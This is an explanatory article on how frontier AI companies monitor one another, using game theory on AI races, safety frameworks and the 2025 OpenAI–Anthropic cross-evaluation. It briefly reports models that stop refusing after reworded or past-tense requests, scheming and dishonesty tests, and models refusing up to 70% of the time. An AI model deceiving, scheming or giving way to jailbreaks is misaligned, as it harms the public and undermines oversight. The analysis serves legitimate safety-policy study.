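# Industry self-policing in AI development: how companies watch one another, settle on shared limits and respond to competitive pressure

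## What self-policing by AI companies means

Self-policing in AI development means that companies check one another's conduct against shared norms and respond to breaches themselves, without a regulator. It mainly concerns the frontier AI companies, the small group developing models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, and each can see at least part of what the others release. Some of the risks they take fall on people who have no dealings with any of them, so one company may have reason to object to how another tests or releases a model.

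Self-policing is the monitoring and enforcement part of industry self-regulation, which is older than AI. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 consumer-protection schemes in fields from advertising to video games, defines self-regulation as groups of firms agreeing to act in prescribed ways, under rules or principles they chose themselves. A group may write, monitor and enforce its rules alone or share the work with a government, which the OECD calls co-regulation. According to the OECD, a scheme's success depends on how strong the commitments are, how much of the industry they cover, how far members keep to them, and what happens to members that don't. These factors make a decent checklist of what a scheme needs, but the study is rather weak evidence that schemes work because it leaves out areas where self-regulation had been ineffective.

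Among AI companies, "self-policing" means that firms watch each other. In US environmental law, the term means that a firm finds its own violations, reports them within 21 days and corrects them in return for lower penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency.

### The companies and their safety frameworks

As of December 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (called xAI in older documents), also build large models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. This matters for safety because a company that sells access to a model can later add a filter or cut off an abusive customer,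 but it can do neither for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Several of these companies share safety information and publish common practices through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members when it published *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, counted every major frontier lab except xAI as a member, but this is true only if "major" means American, since none of the six is a Chinese developer.

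These companies have made most of their promises about dangerous models in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards each capability triggers. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse or protecting its weights from theft. The research organisation METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, again with no Chinese developer among them.

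The frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum describes an "if-then" structure with two tests. The company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards (Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology). If it does, the company adds safeguards and then asks whether the model is now acceptable to release or train further.

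Biological weapons are the standard example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve protections that include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, bounties for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

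### A case: company A and company B

Suppose two frontier AI companies, A and B, sell access to models of similar ability. B releases a new model. Staff at A learn that it will guide a novice through much of the work of making a biological weapon, and that it stops refusing when the user rewords the request a few times. A's own model contains similar knowledge but has much stronger filters. Nobody has been harmed yet, and A knows of no law that B has broken.

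A has grounds for complaint only if B has crossed a line. A boundary norm is a shared expectation that no company will cross a stated line, or will cross it only once stated safeguards are in place. In this example, the norm might be that no company releases a model that can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon unless the model's safeguards are hard to get around. If B broke that norm to get to market sooner while others kept to it, that would be a defection.

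A best practice is weaker than a boundary norm. If company A's filters catch more than company B's, and both are good enough, B is doing worse than A but has not breached anything. A technical standard specifies how to build or measure something, such as how to test whether a filter holds. It can make a boundary norm much easier to apply, but a company can follow a testing standard fully, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. A contract binds those who signed it, and a court will enforce it. A boundary norm can apply to B even if B has signed nothing, provided B knows that the other companies expect it to stay within the limit.

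Such a norm partly exists. The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus that safety frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and nine of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting a deployment. But each company wrote these commitments for itself, and they become a norm only when one company treats another's breach as its own concern too.

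### The four steps

In self-policing, company A has to observe what company B did, compare that with the norm, respond to B, and adjust its own conduct.

A can open an account and test B's model, since it is on sale, but A has to establish two separate facts. The first is that the model really helps, rather than producing confident text that would fail in a laboratory. Establishing this takes biologists and time; Anthropic, for example, has run trials measuring how much one of its models helped novices. The second is that B's safeguards are weak, which is hard to judge because some safeguards are invisible from outside. A tester at A who gets a dangerous answer can't see whether B's monitoring flagged the account and closed it an hour later. If B uses a model only inside the company, A may see nothing at all. The detection lag, which is the time between a defection and the moment rivals learn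 of it, has to be short enough for a response to do some good, and with an open-weight model even a short lag may be too long.

To compare, A needs a norm precise enough to apply and a version of it that B accepts. Companies' existing thresholds are similar but not identical, so A and B could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether B did anything wrong. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. B could also reply that a third company's model already gives the same help, so its own release adds little. This argument relies on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a world in which a rival's model is already available. The Frontier Model Forum treats the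 choice of baseline as an open question. A fixed historical baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with less stringent safeguards, while a moving one can lead to "risk creep", in which each release is justified by the one before.

If A concludes that B did, it can call B privately, raise the matter through the Frontier Model Forum, tell the government, or publish what it found, but it cannot make B withdraw the model. For any of these responses to work, ignoring A has to hurt B more than fixing the problem would, whether through lost customers, staff or reputation, or through attention from officials. B and everyone else also have to believe the complaint, and they have reason to doubt it because A stands to win business if B's model looks dangerous. In this case, publishing the finding would also tell would-be attackers which model to use.

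Finally, A must decide what to do with its own models. It might keep its filters as they are, strengthen them, delay its next model until the matter is settled, or decide that strict filters are pointless now that B's model is available. If companies across the industry make that last choice, the result is a race to the bottom, in which they weaken their safety practices in response to one another. In a race to the top, they respond to one another by strengthening those practices. A's changes to its own conduct can discipline B only if B can foresee them and cares about them.

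The closest written version of this process is an appendix to Anthropic's policy, which lists three commitments related to competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. The remaining commitment is broader. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

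An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will observe its rivals, compare itself with them and adjust. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. The appendix's three commitments apply to rivals that are behind or doing well on safety, and none covers what Anthropic would do about a rival with a dangerous model and poor safeguards. Anthropic does plan to keep its own biological-weapons protections whatever others do, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But the appendix includes no step for confronting the rival. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside research group's analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, notes that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match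 them, but left its existing protections in place.

### What self-policing is not

People often use "self-policing" to mean a company's promise about its own conduct, such as a safety framework. If company A promises strong filters and keeps its word, company B has no obligation to do the same, and no one else necessarily holds A to its promise. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, reasoning that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such cases. Under self-policing in the full sense, xAI's competitors would have questioned the release themselves.

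Government regulation differs from self-policing in who can compel a company to act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The two approaches can overlap. California already requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so some promises that began as voluntary are now backed by law. Thomas proposes another mixture, modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules and can fine or expel a firm, but every brokerage must belong to it by law, and a federal agency approves the rules. In Thomas's version, a lab that released a model without completing the required biological-risk tests would face a fine and suspension of the model, penalties that a company cannot impose on a rival. Voluntary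 cooperation with officials also differs from self-policing, because a developer that lets the government examine a model before release is accepting a government check, in which its rivals may have no part.

In third-party certification, an outside assessor examines B against a standard and reports the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), favours embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. Such an assessor could see the account monitoring that A cannot, which would make A's first step far easier. But the assessor does not compete with B and has no models of its own to hold back or speed up. If B fails the assessment and nobody reacts, self-policing has failed even though certification has worked.

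Self-policing can resemble a cartel, whose members agree to limit competition for their own gain, typically by fixing prices or holding back output. A and B might agree not to sell a certain kind of model for two years, and the wording could be the same whether they feared an epidemic or wanted to keep prices up. Good motives would not necessarily make the agreement legal. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that American law usually treats an agreement among competitors to refuse to produce certain products as illegal in itself. A's conduct in the case above is further from such an agreement, because A can test B's model, complain about it and change its own plans without agreeing on anything with B.

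### The position in December 2026

AI companies are now trying to make self-policing more formal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working with rivals on such a body. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relays reporting that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, though they first wanted a federal role. They modeled it on FINRA. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

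Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The planned standards body still lacks the parts that would matter most to company A. Its founders have not set out any enforcement powers. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), they also do not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, although a model from one of those developers could come under the standards later if it proved capable enough.

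## Why a company might hold back, and why it might not

Company A has found that company B is selling a dangerous model behind weak filters, and must decide what to do with its own models. Strong filters cost money and turn away some customers, and delaying a release costs more. Whether A gains by accepting those costs depends partly on what B does, and B faces the same problem with A. Game theory studies decisions like this. In the games below, "holding back" means keeping a safeguard or delaying a model, and "racing" means dropping the safeguard or releasing at once. The payoffs are made-up numbers, and higher is better for the company.

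### A single decision

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Hold back | 5 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing no matter what company B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B's payoffs mirror A's, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Watching B doesn't help A in this game, because racing is A's better choice whatever B plans to do.

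Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how safety work could fall into this trap. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. They end up roughly where they started, but with riskier systems. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a harsher version in their model of competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

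In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, A now does worse by racing while B holds back than by holding back together with B (3 against 4). If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better once p exceeds two-thirds. Observing B can change A's best choice, for example by raising A's estimate of p from 60% to 70%. But mutual racing is also stable. If each company expects the other to race, each does better by racing, and both get 2 when they could have had 4.

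At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do, which would make their competition an assurance game. The evidence is fairly weak, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to slow down and would lose nothing by saying so.

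Researchers disagree about this as well. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the pessimistic game, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, rejects it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the payoffs, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. If the prize might destroy whoever wins it, a payoff of 5 for winning is too high.

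Whether companies A and B are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the danger. They may be in an assurance game over a system that both think could escape human control and ruin them along with everyone else. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma over B's biology-capable model, since most victims of an attack that used it would have no connection to either company.

A company may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay deployment for this reason, although a first-mover advantage can also push them to deploy too early. A rival that sees only the delay could easily mistake it for cooperation.

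### The same decision, repeated

AI companies meet again with every new model, so A can make its next decision depend on B's last one. Suppose each company holds back until it learns that the other has raced, and from then on races for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round, so that a patient company has a δ close to 1. If both hold back forever, A gets 3 in every round. If A defects and B notices after k rounds, A gets 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that. Averaged over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less, defection is worth 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or 5 − 4δᵏ. Holding back pays if 3 is at least that much, which gives the condition

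δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what A gains per round while nobody notices, and the bottom is how far A's payoff falls once B responds. δ must be at least 0.50 if B notices after one round, 0.71 after two, 0.79 after three and 0.84 after four. The detection lag, which was irrelevant in the single prisoner's dilemma, now affects how patient a company has to be.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches the same fraction for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In its model, monitors are more likely to catch a breach in time if they monitor more intensively or have longer to respond. With the payoffs used here, a country complies if the chance of catching a breach in time is at least one half. Halving the time available to respond doubles the monitoring intensity needed.

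Repetition only helps companies that expect the game to continue. Suppose each round carries a 20% chance that someone wins outright, perhaps with a system nobody else can catch up with, after which nothing A or B does affects their payoffs. A discount factor of 0.9 then becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That cuts the longest lag restraint can survive from six rounds to two (0.72² is 0.52, but 0.72³ is 0.37), or from eighteen months to six if a round lasts three months. The calculation also assumes that racing doesn't improve A's own chance of winning, and restraint is harder still if it does. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a one-shot game.

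So far A has assumed that B starts by holding back. If B might instead race from the first round whatever A does, A also needs some trust that B will cooperate. The table gives the lowest probability of B being a cooperator at which A should cooperate too.

| Rounds before a defection comes to light | Trust needed at δ = 0.9 | Trust needed at δ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 87% |
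| 3 | 23% | No amount is enough |
| 4 | 36% | No amount is enough |

When detection is quick, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in which cooperation is easy to reach, because company A loses little by cooperating for a round and switching to racing if it finds that company B is racing. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if detection is slow and there is a real chance that one company will win outright.

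Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model with fewer made-up features. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and whenever the leading firm's models get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh study whether the firms will keep to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

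If the risk is low enough, companies won't hold back. If it is high enough, pacing is stable but racing at full speed forever is not, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. At risk levels in between, both pacing and racing are stable. In one example from this middle range, two firms that start level each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing too.

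Fudenberg and Koh then consider a case in which neither firm can see its rival's newest models until they are deployed. This lag lets a firm sprint in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo after finding out. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than some critical length. Embedded evaluators would shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before release. But better monitoring helps only at intermediate risk, because at low risk no amount of visibility produces pacing, and at high risk pacing can hold whatever the lag.

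Faster detection can even make firms less willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, and each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. When news travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind for a long time before its rival finds out and follows. But when news travels quickly, each firm is tempted to keep racing until its rival has demonstrably stopped, because it loses little by waiting for proof. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about one in twelve. The two can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of the model's time on average. With a shorter delay, the agreement breaks down, and stopping becomes worthwhile again only once the average delay is below about 0.56. The effect depends on trust being low to begin with, but it is a reason to doubt that modest improvements in monitoring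 always help.

### False alarms and additional rivals

In the calculations above, A never accuses B wrongly. In practice it sometimes will, because it can't see all of B's safeguards. The classic paper on this problem is Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms in their model form a cartel to keep output low, but each can see only the market price. A low price might mean that a member has cheated or that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms produce more for a fixed period, then return to the agreement. Nobody cheats in the resulting equilibrium, but price wars still break out repeatedly. The firms can't ignore low prices, because cheating would then be profitable.

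In the repeated game, suppose δ = 0.9, the lag is one round, and each round carries a 10% chance of a false alarm that both A and B see. If they respond by racing forever, the average value of cooperating falls from 3 to 2.05, which removes almost half of their gain over mutual racing. If they race for two rounds and then cooperate again, the average is 2.71. A single defection would then give A an average of 2.65, so A still does slightly better by holding back. One round of racing would be too light a punishment even without false alarms, because a defector would gain 2 and then lose only 1.8. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness because it can stop a misreading from starting a cycle of distrust.

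Suspected cheating is harder for AI companies to handle than for a cartel. In Green and Porter's model, every firm in the cartel sees the same price, so the firms start and end their price war together. An AI company's suspicion of a rival, by contrast, is private. If the company drops a safeguard in response to a breach that never happened, the rival sees an unprovoked defection and may retaliate.

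Additional rivals make most of this worse. In the assurance game, if a single racing company can spoil the benefits of restraint, A needs to be two-thirds sure that all of its rivals will hold back. That requires 67% confidence in a single rival, 82% in each of two independent rivals, or 92% in each of five. False alarms also become more likely. If A has a 5% chance of misreading any one rival in a given round, it has a 23% chance of misreading at least one of five. And if A can punish a violator only by racing, it also punishes the companies that kept to the norm.

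### Why more information can raise the danger

Seeing what a rival does usually helps cooperation in repeated games, but in the best-known model of an AI race it appears to do the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

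They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. A few cases worked out from their formulas for two teams show the pattern:

| Setting | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
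| Enmity 1, maximum capability 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The top two rows show the result the paper is known for. Public knowledge is dangerous because of close races. When the top two teams' capabilities differ by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, capped at 1. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes a 90% risk of disaster to stay ahead. A strong team that knew only its own capability would assume its rivals were probably weaker, so it could be careful. With five teams instead of two, the top row becomes 60%, 67% and 67%.

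Armstrong and colleagues point out that the bottom row is an exception. When the teams care less about losing and differ little in capability, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. It is still safest for the teams to know nothing at all, but a company that runs its own tests can hardly choose that.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model two states building a military technology, where a lead only improves the odds of winning and a parameter called decisiveness sets by how much. Public knowledge then leads states that find they are far apart to compete less, but leads states that find they are close to cut safety drastically. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In their main example, public knowledge is safer when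 decisiveness is below 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

They illustrate the harm from ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. When it learned otherwise in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example was chosen to fit the model, so it doesn't test it, but it does show a race that better information might have slowed.

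The AI race currently seems to be one of low decisiveness, where publicity helps. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and a lead of a few months hasn't shut the others out. The race would become much more decisive if one company came to believe that a small lead could become permanent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, similarly finds that a pause is rational in more cases when winning brings a smaller advantage and when neither side is sure that the technology is possible.

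These results concern what teams know about capability, not about safety effort. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable the others are and then choose their precautions once, all at the same time, so they cannot respond to one another's choices. In the repeated game, the useful information is whether B kept its safeguards. The two findings are therefore compatible. A may be safer if it knows that B tested its next model properly but doesn't know that the model is nearly as good as A's own.

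A company that warns others about a dangerous capability may also reveal how advanced its own work is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of such a capability. The warning lets defenders patch their systems, but because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. The rival sometimes speeds up, even though it fully believes the warning. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Paying laboratories to report adds to the total benefit of reporting. Over a wide range, doubling that benefit doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes a rival speed up, so warnings trigger four times as many accelerations. But Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk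 of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and his co-authors model AI development as a race in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development risks a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's own gains. A 2022 paper by Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, lets teams pledge to develop safely and has either their peers or an institution punish those who break the pledge. Han and his co-authors find that this leads to good outcomes for society in all the short races they consider, whereas punishing everyone who takes risks can suppress innovation that would have been worth the risk. Pledges only work this way if someone notices when they are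 broken and can punish it. Companies that never pledge also escape punishment, and they may be the ones that most need watching.

### When cooperation becomes more likely

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- Each company is more confident that the others will cooperate (high trust).
- Mutual cooperation is worth more (shared upside).
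- A company loses less if it cooperates and others don't (low exposure).
- A company gains less by defecting while others cooperate (low advantage).
- Mutual defection is worse for everyone (shared downside).

Apart from trust, these are the four payoffs in the table of games. In the assurance game, moving any one of them by one point in the helpful direction lowers the trust that A needs from two-thirds to a half. A customer who pays more for a safe model, an insurer who covers the losses of a company that waited, and a court that fines a reckless company can therefore all have the same effect on A's decision.

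A single-round prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape, because A gains more by racing even when it is confident that B will hold back. Someone has to cut A's payoff from racing alone from 5 to below 3, or raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to above 5.

AI companies do poorly on low exposure and low advantage. The leading companies are close together, and Askell and colleagues expect close frontrunners to have more to gain from defecting. They note that a first-mover advantage may not exist, and that companies entering a market later often do better. But companies only have to believe in the advantage to act on it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry about defection. Human players chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of private risk and, as the title says, falling behind drove the unsafe choices.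 A laboratory game is very different from a real company's decisions, but the result suggests that the company most likely to defect is the one that is behind.

The shared downside looks stronger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carry on as they are. Much of that harm would fall on other people, though, and a company's payoffs include it only so far as the company cares or someone makes it pay. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, but an epidemic started with the help of company B's AI might not end company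 A's profits.

### Which assumptions fit AI companies

The repeated-game model fits the basic situation well, because there are only a few frontier companies, they interact repeatedly, and each can change course in response to the others. Other assumptions of the model fit less well.

A game with two identical players poorly describes an industry that includes Chinese developers and companies that release open-weight models. Holding back could hurt a company with one main product far more than a company with a large advertising business. A's threat to race if B defects is also odd for a safety-minded company. Carrying it out would create the danger A wanted to avoid, so B may reasonably doubt that A would do it. The games also leave out milder responses that real companies have, such as complaints and publicity.

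The games also treat restraint as a yes-or-no choice, while companies can spend more or less on safety in many ways. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own analysis and add that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. Without a sharp line between cooperation and defection, rivals can't easily tell when to respond.

Finally, in the games, a company knows when it is defecting. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies under pressure to release could lower their standards without realizing it, even while completing every safety process they have. They start from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had for years recorded erosion in the seals of its rocket boosters. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted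 to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The argument rests on three well-documented disasters, so it shows how this drift happens but not how often. If B drifted this way, A would have to notice the change from outside, because B's staff would sincerely deny having lowered their standards. The threat of a response from A would not deter them, since they wouldn't think they had done anything to provoke one.

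## What AI companies can and cannot see of each other's work

Company A can buy access to company B's model, read what B publishes about it, and hire people who used to work on it. Most of what A learns this way is about a model that B finished months ago. A can find out fairly easily if B sells a model with a weak filter, but it will probably never know if B skips a test on a model it uses only internally. Lapses of the second kind may now be more dangerous.

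### Published reports

Companies usually release a frontier model with a system card that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues about how much danger its models pose. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He took the report as moderately good news, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, which competitors also have to assume.

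Risk reports also come late. Anthropic (2025) stopped gathering evidence for its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 on August 20, 2025, and finalized it on October 26, five months after the model went on sale.

Public wording can mislead even when it is accurate. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. A competitor who read only the public version would have inferred a lower and more certain figure than Anthropic's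 own estimate.

METR has reviewed the section on the risks of AI automating research in two of Anthropic's risk reports, and disagreed with Anthropic both times. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this claim. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this second review in November, nearly four months after July 15. Both reviews relied on non-public material, so a competitor could not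 have done them from the published reports alone.

### Testing a rival's released model

Testing a competitor's model is much quicker than waiting for a report. Staff at one company can open an account on the day a competitor releases a model and have their first results within hours. They can also test on a large scale. Anthropic describes a project by participants in its fellowship program and researchers at the Thinking Machines Lab, with more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. The team ran scenarios on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company.

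Commercial terms limit this kind of access. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, and a company that sells access can close a competitor's account. Anthropic did this to OpenAI around the start of August 2025, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, so the dispute did not end safety testing between the two. It did show that a company testing a competitor's model under its own name can do so only as long as the competitor allows it.

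A company testing a competitor's product also sees only how the whole system responds. If the product gives no dangerous answer, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. In either case, the tester can't see the competitor's account monitoring.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic got around part of this problem by running their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, the tests ran in June and early July, and both companies published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

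OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards, or protections outside the model itself, that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company could have arranged this alone. Relaxing these safeguards let the testers see how the other company had trained its model to behave, but it also means the results show little about how well the finished products protected the public.

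OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The first was the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority a model should give to its built-in rules, the instructions of the business deploying it, and the user's requests. The others were jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do something prohibited), hallucinations (confident false statements) and scheming.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
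|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both scored a perfect 1.000 | o3 also scored 1.000 |
| Keeping to the deploying business's instructions when a user pushes against them | The best results of any model | o3 slightly behind, the others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Mostly robust, but weak against requests put in the past tense | o3 and o4-mini scored somewhat higher, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly lower |
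| Avoiding hallucinations | Refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, with low accuracy when they did answer | o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more |
| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weaker when reasoning was on | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak |

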